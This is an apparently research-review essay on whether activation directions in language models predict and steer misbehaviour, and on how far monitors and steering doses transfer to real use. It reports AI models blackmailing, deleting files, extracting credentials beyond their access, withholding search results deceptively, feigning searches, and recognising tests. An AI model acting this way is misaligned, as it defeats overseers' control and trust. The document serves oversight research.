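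Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors during training and deployment as an early warning. It argues that desperation could precede many kinds of misconduct, so a developer wouldn't need a list of specific behaviours to watch for. But such a general signal could also produce many false alarms. In another of Anthropic's examples, the "desperate" vector became active during a coding session merely because the model detected that it was using up its token budget.

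### Pleasant emotions before destructive actions

Anthropic directly compared runs with and without destructive actions for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose system card also appeared in April 2026. Earlier versions of the model, when working as a coding agent, sometimes overwrote another developer's work or deleted files without being asked. The researchers cut off real transcripts of internal use just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. It was less likely to act destructively when it stopped to think first.

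The researchers steered with many emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features, and found three groups with reliable effects. They then measured the emotion and persona vectors in unsteered transcripts, on the turns before a destructive action. They compared these with turns from similar transcripts in which the model was about to stop and think and did nothing harmful.

| Vectors | Before destructive actions, without steering | Effect of adding the vector |
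|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | More active | Less deliberation, more destructive actions |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | Less active | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | Less active | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions |

Monitoring and steering agreed for all three groups. The agreement is more convincing because the researchers chose the groups for their steering effects, so the natural readings could have contradicted those effects. The agreement also comes from transcripts of actual work rather than invented scenarios.

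The comparison uses average activity over many turns, so it doesn't show how often a developer could tell from one reading that a destructive action was coming. Also, all the harmless turns came before a pause to think, so the vectors may only predict whether the model is about to pause, not whether a command it issues without pausing is destructive or harmless. An alarm would have to make that distinction, because most commands from a coding agent are presumably harmless.

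This result also seems to contradict the Sonnet 4.5 result. Adding "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to commit blackmail or cheat, while adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive. The kind of misconduct may explain the difference. In the blackmail transcript, the model reasoned about its situation and chose to do harm under pressure. The destructive coding actions were closer to carelessness, and Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once while negative ones make it stop and consider the risk. The "nervous" vector in Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation, since subtracting it increased blackmail. The explanation is speculative because the two experiments used different models and tasks. Still, a developer who set an alarm for desperation based on the Sonnet results could miss the careless actions in Mythos Preview.

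### A warning sign that stops the misconduct when amplified

Another experiment in Mythos Preview shows that whether a signal causes misconduct may not have a simple yes or no answer. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that the model had done it before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals throughout and peaked when the model suggested reading that memory.

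Subtracting this feature made the search less likely, as one might expect, but so did adding it. When Anthropic's team subtracted the feature, the model didn't consider the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other cases, a moderate amount increased the misconduct, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

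Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The probability of misconduct then has two parts:

P(misconduct) = P(the model considers the action) × P(it goes ahead once it has considered it)

For example, suppose that without steering the model considers the search in 80 percent of runs and goes ahead in 90 percent of those, for a misconduct rate of 72 percent. Subtracting the feature might make the model consider the search in only 10 percent of runs but still go ahead in 90 percent of those, which lowers the misconduct rate to 9 percent. Adding a lot of the feature might make the model consider the search in every run but go ahead in only 10 percent, for a misconduct rate of 10 percent. The feature could still be a useful warning sign, because it is active when the model considers something risky. But a developer who saw that adding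 it reduced misconduct might wrongly conclude that its activity without steering also protects against misconduct.

The emotion vectors offer some support for this explanation. The ten most similar to the feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the cosine similarities were small, about 0.13 for those three.

Anthropic also looked for features that explained how the model's misconduct changed during training, with little success. It found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed and the effect of steering with it. That effect also often changed as training went on, so a feature that promotes misconduct in one snapshot may do something else in a later one.

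### A direction from a model's own differing responses

Emotion vectors come from stories and may capture much that is irrelevant to a particular behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) instead built a direction from the behaviour itself. He gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, typically because they call for the wrong tone or emphasis in an ordinary situation. A panel of language models judged that Llama had asked a clarifying question in 42 cases. In almost all the others, it did what the user wanted. The behaviour isn't misconduct, but the experiment tests the same direction in more ways than most studies of misconduct do.

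Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would ask a clarifying question, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (0.5 is chance). Some of that accuracy must come from the prompts, since a model is more likely to ask about an ambiguous request. To estimate how much, he trained the same kind of probe on the activations of a much smaller Llama model that had not produced any of the responses, and that probe reached 0.72. The gap suggests that the larger model's activations contain information about its own behaviour, although he notes that the larger model may just represent the prompts in more detail.

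He steered the model with a difference-in-means vector computed from half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The model always output its most likely next token, so differences between runs had to come from the steering.

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ask a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

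The same kind of vector also predicted the model's natural behaviour. A vector built from half of the requests was tested on the other half, where it distinguished requests that led to a clarifying question from those that did not with an AUC of 0.89. Swapping the halves gave an AUC of 0.96.

Ablation provides the best evidence that the direction contributes to clarifying questions even when the model isn't being steered. Removing the direction at every layer reduced these questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the numbers at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most responses. The model still asked some questions after the ablation, so the direction isn't the only cause.

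Like other readings from the end of a prompt, these reflect differences between requests, not between runs of the same request. The direction may also represent how ambiguous a request is rather than a decision to ask about it. It would then still be a cause of the behaviour, but an earlier one.

### Features for deception without a steering test

A feature's label can make the feature seem to explain a behavior even when nobody has tested its effect. Anthropic investigated a case of deception by omission in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated auditor had answered the model's web search with invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a crisis. The model didn't mention these results to the user and gave an answer from its existing knowledge that contradicted them.

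A feature for prompt injection was active on the search results. Before the model answered, features for ignoring such injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. During the answer, a feature for fake explanations was active. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly recognised the results as planted, which may have been why it didn't mention them, and that it internally treated its silence as concealment.

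The researchers then looked for the same features in a random subset of transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good responses, and found a number of similar cases. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters, as its developers would usually want. The "holding back" feature was active even in cases where the silence was probably harmless, so a developer can't tell from this feature alone whether the model is deceiving a user.

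A feature for fraud or deception had a similar problem. It responds to descriptions of scams, often ones in which someone assumes a false identity, and makes words such as "fake" and "disguise" more likely. It was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. A monitor based on this feature would flag honest role-play as deception. Anthropic suggested that the model might have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse if it was, but could not rule out that the model represented the role-play itself as deceptive.

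The team also had the model continue the transcripts in other voices, such as an outside analyst's. In 12 of 30 analyses of the search case, it wrote that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This supports the idea that the model associates such omissions with deception, but it doesn't show that the association influenced the original answer. The model may make the connection only when analyzing the text afterward.

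Anthropic's investigation of the omissions reports no steering with these features. The model may have stayed silent because it had learned to ignore planted text, in which case the "holding back" feature would be a by-product. To find out, researchers could subtract the "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back" features separately and see which change makes the model mention the search results. Only adding the "holding back" feature would be a poor test because it might make Opus 4.5 more open, just as amplifying the feature for risky code made Mythos Preview refuse.

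## How closely do the monitored rollouts resemble real use?

Most of the monitored rollouts do not closely resemble real use. Researchers usually read the directions while a model followed a system prompt that asked for a trait, talked to a simulated user, or worked through a scenario designed to elicit misconduct. Some studies used public logs of real conversations, but the people in those logs are not typical customers. Only two studies, both by Anthropic, used sessions from actual work, all from inside the company. Researchers rely on artificial settings partly because misconduct is rare in ordinary use, and a thousand normal conversations would often contain none.

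In the table, misconduct counts as unprompted if nobody told the model to misbehave, even if the scenario encouraged it.

| Case | Source of the unsteered text | Who wrote the prompts | Misconduct unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors in chat | Graded system prompts | Researchers | No, some prompts asked for the trait |
| Persona vectors in training data | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Public users | Not measured in the chats |
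| Assistant Axis | Simulated conversations | Mostly a frontier model | In a few case studies |
| Refusal directions | Sets of harmful and harmless requests | Mostly benchmark creators | No, the requests asked for harm |
| Test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | Honeypot scenarios | Researchers | Yes, in an earlier snapshot |
| Test awareness in Qwen3.5-27B | WildChat and benchmarks | Public users and benchmark creators | Not measured |
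| Emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail and coding scenarios | Researchers | Yes |
| Emotion vectors in Mythos Preview | Internal coding work | Internal users | Yes |
| Test awareness in Sonnet 5 | Audits and internal coding work | An auditor model and internal users | Not linked to the readings |

### Public chat logs

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat each contain about a million conversations with real people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models or compare two side by side. Many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of prompts built from the same template,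 which scripts may have submitted in bulk.

Anthropic's team used these conversations to predict how training data would change a model's character. For that purpose it matters little which model wrote the replies, since developers often train on text from other models. But a monitor in deployment reads a model's own replies, and about half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. Lu and colleagues found that their persona components explain 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in activations across 18,777 responses from the same dataset, but that figure doesn't show how often real conversations drift.

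Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the second dataset, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account but had to agree to let the researchers publish their chats. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46 percent of user messages as toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the two, flagged 6.05 percent, compared with 3.08 percent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of what it flagged in WildChat was sexual. The team suspects that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Most users probably came from the IT community. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot chats, but describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset.

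Repeated prompts can make a monitor look better tested than it is. One jailbreak that circulated online appears in WildChat 3,903 times, from only 211 users. A direction that responded to that one prompt would seem to have detected thousands of attacks. WildChat's conversations are also short, averaging about 2.5 exchanges, and only 3.7 percent continue beyond ten. They offer little chance to study the slow drift that Lu and colleagues looked for in conversations of up to 15 turns.

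People who consent to being recorded may write differently because they know that researchers are recording them. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chats that users had already made public, reduces this effect but introduces a selection bias, since people share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

In Donnelly and colleagues' WildChat sample, 9.5 percent of the original Qwen3.5-27B's outputs included a suspicion that the user was testing its behaviour, and 7.5 percent described the prompt as looking like a test question. Suspicion of behavioural testing was less common on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, at 7.5 percent. Labelling every WildChat prompt as real use would therefore misclassify some of them. Donnelly's team avoided this problem by relying on the section sign.

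### WildChat as a proxy for deployment

A dataset with unusual users may still give a fair idea of how often a model misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. After the new model's release, they compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate in live ChatGPT traffic.

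They then repeated the procedure with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5-series models. They measured errors as factors, so predicting twice or half the true rate counts as an error of 2. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

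With an error of 2.44, WildChat can still be used to distinguish common problems from rare ones. In production, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 30 times the rate for disallowed self-harm content (3.7). WildChat is less useful for deciding whether a new version is slightly better than the last. The validation also favours OpenAI, because WildChat came from ChatGPT users and the team compared it with ChatGPT traffic. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, and the team did not test it as a proxy for agents that use tools.

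Williams and colleagues judged misbehaviour from the model's replies and reasoning, not its activations, so their results don't show how closely a direction's AUC on WildChat would match its AUC in deployment. For example, if WildChat's harmful requests are blunter than those of ordinary customers, they will be easier to detect with a direction.

### Why researchers provoke misconduct

Suppose a model misbehaves in one rollout out of 10,000, which lies between the two GPT-5.4 rates above. The chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no misconduct at all is

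(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

It takes about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and one case is not enough to test a monitor. Collecting ten cases would take about 100,000 rollouts on average. With ten cases and many good runs, an AUC of 0.8 would still have a margin of error of about ±0.17, by a standard approximation.

Scenarios that provoke misconduct solve this problem. At the early Sonnet 4.5 snapshot's blackmail rate of 22 percent, 1,000 runs would supply about 220 cases. But a monitor that works well there could be useless in deployment. Imagine one that catches 90 percent of misconduct and wrongly flags 1 percent of good runs:

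| | Misconduct | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of the scenario | 220 | 198 | 8 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 ordinary runs | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The monitor separates the two kinds of run equally well in both rows, so its AUC can be the same. The share of alarms that are correct falls only because misconduct is rarer.

Researchers can get more cases without inventing a scenario. One way is to rerun real transcripts from just before a destructive action, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This keeps the real context, but it only works for kinds of misconduct that have already happened. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards. For example, if researchers sample them 100 times as often as others, each one should count for a hundredth as much in the estimate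 of the overall rate.

### How provoked behaviour differs from real use

Graded system prompts exaggerate how much a trait varies. Simulated users stay in the conversation as long as the experiment requires, while most real users leave after a few messages. Those who stay may include the vulnerable people developers worry about most, so long simulated conversations are still worth studying, although they can't show how often such conversations occur in real use.

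Deliberately difficult prompts also seem to be a poor guide to changes in a model's everyday behaviour, though the sample is small. OpenAI maintains a set of production prompts that have previously led its models to misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, results on this set predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of 13 cases. Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments predicted it in 12. Researchers studying refusal directions rely heavily on such difficult prompts.

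Models can also recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. The copy answered yes for at least 98.9 percent of transcripts in every category of conventional test, compared with 5.38 percent of production conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018 percent of production conversations. A feature that represents suspicion of a test may therefore be active in most honeypot runs and inactive in most real ones, so how it varies among honeypots may be little use for predicting its behaviour in deployment.

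To resemble real use, rollouts need realistic tools as well as realistic prompts. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. This means using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. In a separate experiment on coding agents, another model saw two continuations, one real and one with simulated tool results, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the codebase, past tool results and read-only network access.

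### What Claude Sonnet 5's activations reveal about its tests

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic compared tests by its automated auditor with real internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The researchers used three difference-in-means vectors. One contrasts a simulated test with an ordinary conversation, another monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third concerns agents that change their behaviour when someone is watching. The researchers sampled 300 tokens of the model's own turns from each transcript, took the highest score on each vector and averaged the three scores. They then calculated the AUC for ranking test transcripts above real ones. They also asked Sonnet 5 at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic test.

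Both measures worked best on fully invented scenarios in which the auditor also made up the tool results. The model's own ratings partly separated tests based on real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, but the vectors did not. The ratings failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Anthropic's summary describes the model's internal representations as "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", which is too strong for the most realistic tests.

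The vectors may also have succeeded on fully invented scenarios simply by distinguishing coding from other subjects, since those scenarios included many kinds of conversation while the real transcripts all came from Claude Code. The scores also depended on which model had written the text. In the tests based on real sessions, the comparison transcripts came from other models. The vectors scored these transcripts higher than Sonnet 5's own coding sessions, while the model's ratings put them lower. This is a reason for caution about readings on logged chats, where another model usually wrote the replies.

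Anthropic also reports that evaluation awareness has had only "modest behavioral effects" so far, but its summary gives no figure for them. The comparison with real sessions, which Anthropic calls lightweight, doesn't test these effects because it involved no steering. Sonnet 5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 6 percent of the audit transcripts, significantly more often than earlier models did. It generally did so in the most extreme scenarios.

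### Tests on production conversations

The Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 studies come closest to testing directions on production conversations. Both used internal sessions, which differ from customers' conversations, and Anthropic notes that signs of internal use may make a model more suspicious than it would be elsewhere. Only the Mythos Preview study both linked its readings to misconduct and steered with the same vectors. No other case study reports how well a direction predicts misconduct in a commercial product's ordinary traffic.

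A developer could run such a test by recording activations during a simulated deployment. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 production replies from GPT-5.4. At the observed rates, that many replies would include about 250 cases of calculator hacking, enough to estimate an AUC well, and about 26 of disallowed self-harm content. More serious failures may be far rarer. A million simulated conversations would probably contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so researchers would still have to provoke such failures to test monitors for them.

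## How far beyond natural activation levels does steering have to go?

Steering may produce activations unlike any in unsteered rollouts, even rollouts that closely resemble real use. Researchers usually choose the steering strength that has the largest visible effect while keeping the text readable. They rarely report how that strength compares with the natural range, which is the spread of projections onto the direction in unsteered rollouts. A rough calculation suggests that many published strengths lie well outside this range. Steering at such strengths can show that a direction can change a behaviour, but the size of the change is a poor guide to the direction's effect in ordinary use.

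### Two units of dose

The dose is the distance α that a researcher moves an activation along a direction. There are two useful ways to express it:

dose in standard deviations = α / σ

dose as a share of the norm = α / ‖h‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the projections in unsteered rollouts, so a shift measured in σ is relative to how much the projection varies without steering. The norm ‖h‖ is the length of the whole activation vector.

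Suppose the norm is 100 and σ is 2. A push of 10 percent of the norm is 10 units, or 5 standard deviations. If natural projections followed a bell curve, fewer than one token in three million would lie that far above the average. If σ were 10, the same push would be only one standard deviation, and about one token in six would exceed it without any steering. Researchers who report a push as a share of the norm therefore also need to report σ to show how far it goes beyond natural levels.

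Even a small share of the norm can be many standard deviations, because thousands of dimensions contribute to an activation's length. If activations varied equally in all d dimensions, σ would be about ‖h‖/√d, and a push of a fraction f of the norm would come to

f√d standard deviations

With 5,000 dimensions, 10 percent of the norm is about 7 standard deviations, but this is only a rough guide. The figure is lower if directions for important concepts vary more than the average direction, as they probably do. It is higher if activations share a large constant component, which may be the case, because that component adds to the norm but not to the variation.

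### Many tokens and several layers

A steering strength of 5 standard deviations is the size of the push on one token at one layer, but steering often acts on every token. Natural signals can be much briefer. In Anthropic's blackmail transcript, for example, the "desperate" vector spiked while the model decided what to do and then returned to normal. If a natural signal reaches 5 standard deviations on 10 tokens out of 1,000, it raises the average across all 1,000 by 0.05 standard deviations. Steering at the same strength throughout raises the average by 5, a hundred times as much. Attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so each later token is affected by both the earlier steering and its own push.

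Pushes at different layers also add up. Donnelly and colleagues steered their marker-writing Qwen model at six layers, using 10 percent of the median norm per layer towards "test" and 12 percent towards "real use". If the layers in between passed the pushes on unchanged, the total would be 60 or 72 percent of the norm for vectors pointing the same way, and √6 times a single push, or about 24 or 29 percent, for perpendicular vectors. With a norm of 100 and a σ of 2, the total push towards "test" would be between 12 and 30 standard deviations. It could be even lower if later layers cancel part of the push.

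### The strengths in the case studies

| Case | Published strength | What a comparison with the natural range still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors and task preferences | Half the average norm | The natural spread |
| Test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | A multiple of the average norm for SAE features | The multiple and the natural spread |
| Test awareness in Qwen3.5-27B | 10% or 12% of the median norm at each of six layers | The natural spread |
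| Persona vectors during fine-tuning | Coefficients up to 3 | The vector's length and the natural spread |
| Refusal, by ablation | The whole natural component | Where zero lies in the natural range |
| Assistant Axis, by capping | A threshold near the 25th percentile of recorded projections | Nothing for the threshold itself |

The emotion study used the largest stated steering strength. When Anthropic tested how emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences among tasks, it steered at half the average norm across several middle layers, though only on the tokens that described the steered activities. By the rough formula, that would be 35 standard deviations per layer in a model with 5,000 dimensions. The vectors whose natural activity best predicted preference also had the largest steering effects, so monitoring and steering agreed even at this very high strength. This supports the ranking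 of the vectors but doesn't show how many points a natural rise in "blissful" would add to a preference.

For the evaluation-awareness experiments in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic set the length of its SAE vectors to a multiple of the average norm but did not publish the multiple, so an outside reader can't tell whether the steering behind the 8 to 9 percent misconduct rate was twice or twenty times the natural variation. The contrastive vectors varied in length, and the longer audits needed a lower strength. Anthropic wanted more systematic ways to choose strengths and detect damage.

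How far a persona-vector coefficient moves an activation depends on the vector's length. If a researcher adds a difference-in-means vector at its original length, a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by the average difference between activations for responses with and without the trait, and a coefficient of 3 moves it three times as far. If the researcher has rescaled the vector to length 1, a coefficient of 3 might move the activation only slightly. Tang and colleagues' coefficients are therefore easy to compare with each other but not with the steering strengths in the other studies.

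Ablation can also push activations outside their natural range, even though it only removes a component already present. It sets the projection to zero, which may be far from natural values. If projections average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, ablation moves a typical activation by 10 standard deviations. For refusal, this matters less if harmless requests already have projections near zero, since ablation then makes harmful requests resemble harmless ones along that direction.

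Other teams set steering strength by how much damage it causes, as Wang and colleagues did with their 10 percent limit on incoherent output. This makes side effects comparable across features, but two features steered to that limit may be at very different distances from their natural activation levels. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic deliberately exceeded the natural range by clamping SAE features (fixing them at a chosen value) at multiples of the highest activation recorded.

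### Equal shares of the norm, unequal effects

Models differ widely in how strongly they can be steered before their output degenerates. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, empathy and strictness in refusing, and steered three open-weight models at one middle layer and every token. For each behaviour, they looked for the highest strength at which no sampled response degenerated. They counted a response as degenerate if it was too repetitive or if its perplexity under the unsteered model, a measure of how surprising that model finds the text, rose by more than 20 percent.

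| Model | Highest usable strength, as a share of the average norm |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.8% to 6%, depending on the behaviour |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% to 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% to 80% |

A steering push that is a small share of the activation norm is not necessarily mild. A push of 10 percent would be too strong for every behaviour in Gemma-3-4B but only a third of the lowest limit in Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that a few very large components make up most of the norm in the Gemma models, so 10 percent of it is far larger than the other components.

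The choice of layers also matters. When Donnelly and colleagues steered towards "real use" at 12 percent on six layers between 20 and 40, 46.6 percent of answers to StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, still contained the section sign, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. When they moved the six layers four places earlier, the sign remained in 53.6 percent of answers and accuracy fell by 3.4 points. When they moved them four places later, the figures were 57.4 percent and 4.8 points.

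### One direction against one sentence

A sentence in the prompt can change behaviour more than strong steering can. Telling the marker-writing model "You are not currently being evaluated" cut its use of the sign on MMLU from 99.7 to 0.1 percent, while steering towards "real use" at six layers reduced it only to 90.6 percent. Telling the model that an evaluation was under way made it use the sign almost every time on HarmBench, while steering in that direction raised the rate only to 40.8 percent.

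The sentence works through activations that the model computes from ordinary text, without steering. It probably changes many directions at once, so steering along only one of them has to be strong to make up for the others. The comparison somewhat favours the sentence, because the model had learned a rule about being evaluated and the sentence directly settles whether the rule applies. Researchers could still use such a sentence to choose a steering strength, by measuring how far it moves the projection and then steering by that amount. If the behaviour hardly changed, they would know that this direction accounts for little of the sentence's effect.

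### What goes wrong at high doses

The most obvious failure is that the text stops making sense. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from punctuation habits to personality traits and impersonations of Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. On average, the trait grew stronger up to a low or moderate coefficient and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The weakening doesn't mean that the direction had stopped promoting the trait, since a trait such as flattery is hard for a judge model to detect in incoherent text.

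Across all trials, the steered responses averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted instead. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 with prompting. These averages appear to include coefficients far above the best one, so careful tuning would reduce relevance and coherence less.

Steering can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to change, even while the text stays coherent. Ong and colleagues had a judge model score every steered response on all 67 behaviours. Within the usable strengths, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects come from what the vectors represent rather than from general disruption. However, the check with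 random directions covered only a few combinations.

A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in these changes. It ranged from terser responses to longer ones with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions. This matters for safety tests because a steered model that writes more has more chances to say something harmful. Correcting the scores for response length did not remove the pattern, so that simple correction isn't enough.

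Comparing steering vectors beforehand predicts side effects poorly. The best variant of cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive relationship with its measured effect on refusal. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which a symmetric measure like cosine similarity can't capture. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

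Strong steering may also make the probes that researchers use to read activations less reliable. Ong and colleagues trained probes for each behaviour on unsteered text, then applied them to the shift in activations that steering caused, to predict which behaviours would change. In Gemma-3-4B, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual changes. When the researchers fitted new readouts to steered data and tested them on held-out vectors, the correlation rose to 0.65, compared with 0.23 for readouts fitted to shuffled data.

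So the steered activations contained information that the original probes missed. Ong and colleagues suggest that steering can move activations outside the region the probes were trained on. Another possibility is that the probes had learned features that accompany a behaviour in ordinary text without causing it. In either case, a probe that works on unsteered text may give wrong results on a steered model. For example, it may indicate that the model is no longer aware of being tested when it still is.

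### From a high dose to a natural one

Suppose steering at 5 standard deviations raises misconduct by 8 percentage points, and a researcher wants to know the effect of a natural rise of one standard deviation. The answer depends on the shape of the curve between the two:

| Shape of the response | Extra misconduct at one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.6 points |
| Straight line that is complete at 2 standard deviations, then flat | 4 points |
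| Straight line in log-odds, starting from a rate of 0.1% | 0.14 points |
| No effect below a threshold of 2 standard deviations | 0 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Many statistical models assume that causes add up on this scale, which makes rates near 0 or 100 percent hard to move at first. The published dose curve for the marker-writing model has this shape. Donnelly and colleagues steered it towards "real use" on 500 StrategyQA questions at increasing strengths:

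| Push per layer | None | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the sign | 98.1% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 69.0% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −7.4 |

The 12 percent push reduced the share of answers with the sign by 51.5 percentage points. The 8 percent push left the sign in 82.8 percent of answers. A straight line from zero to the 12 percent result predicts 64 percent, while a straight line in log-odds predicts 77 percent, which is much closer. For a 1 percent push, the first line predicts a drop of 4.3 points and the second a drop of less than 1 point. Neither prediction is reliable, because there are no measurements between zero and 8 percent, where the natural range may well lie.

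Steering the same model towards "test" on WildChat raised the sign rate from 4.4 percent to 23.6 percent at a push of 8 percent and 34.4 percent at 11 percent. This curve is less distinctive because it fits both kinds of line within the margin of error.

Ong and colleagues' results give more support to a straight-line relationship. They fitted a straight line to one to five strengths for each prompt, and a statistical test rejected it in 12 to 23 percent of cases, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Allowing for a curve explained a median of only 6 to 7.5 percentage points more of the variation. But they measured common traits on a graded scale, where scores can often rise or fall. Misconduct that almost never happens without steering starts at the bottom of its scale, so its response to steering is more likely to have a threshold or a slow start.

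Extrapolating from strong steering can also underestimate the effect at natural activation levels. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, subtracting the direction at strength 12 reduced the share of responses containing one from 40 percent to zero. Linear extrapolation from that result would give a drop of 10 points at strength 3, but the actual drop was 24, because the rate had nearly reached zero well before strength 12. The effect can also reverse, as with the "anger" vector in Sonnet 4.5, where blackmail rose at a moderate strength and fell at a high one.

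Researchers still have a practical reason to start with strong steering, because a small test can miss a weak effect. If steering by one standard deviation raised the misconduct rate from zero to 1.6 percent, a test with 100 prompts would have a 20 percent chance of finding no misconduct.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

Some behaviours hardly respond to steering at any usable strength. In Ong and colleagues' study, steering reliably changed 52 of the 67 target behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers would save effort and avoid some misleading null results if they could tell from a vector whether it would work.

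Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering quality and the length of the raw difference between positive and negative examples across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). With 50 data points, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2. They also describe this separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, which leaves some doubt about what they compared. They measured quality by the trait score after steering, which can be high for a trait the model already had.

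There is a good reason why a longer vector needn't be a better one. An average over few examples contains noise, and the noise adds length. If the true difference has length 3 and the noise in a single pair of examples has length 20, the average over n pairs has a length of about

√(3² + 20²/n)

This is 7 with 10 pairs, mostly from noise, and 3.2 with 400 pairs, nearly all from the true difference. Bas and Novak saw this pattern when they varied the number of examples. More examples reduced the raw separation but improved steering, and for a vegan persona they allowed higher steering coefficients before quality collapsed.

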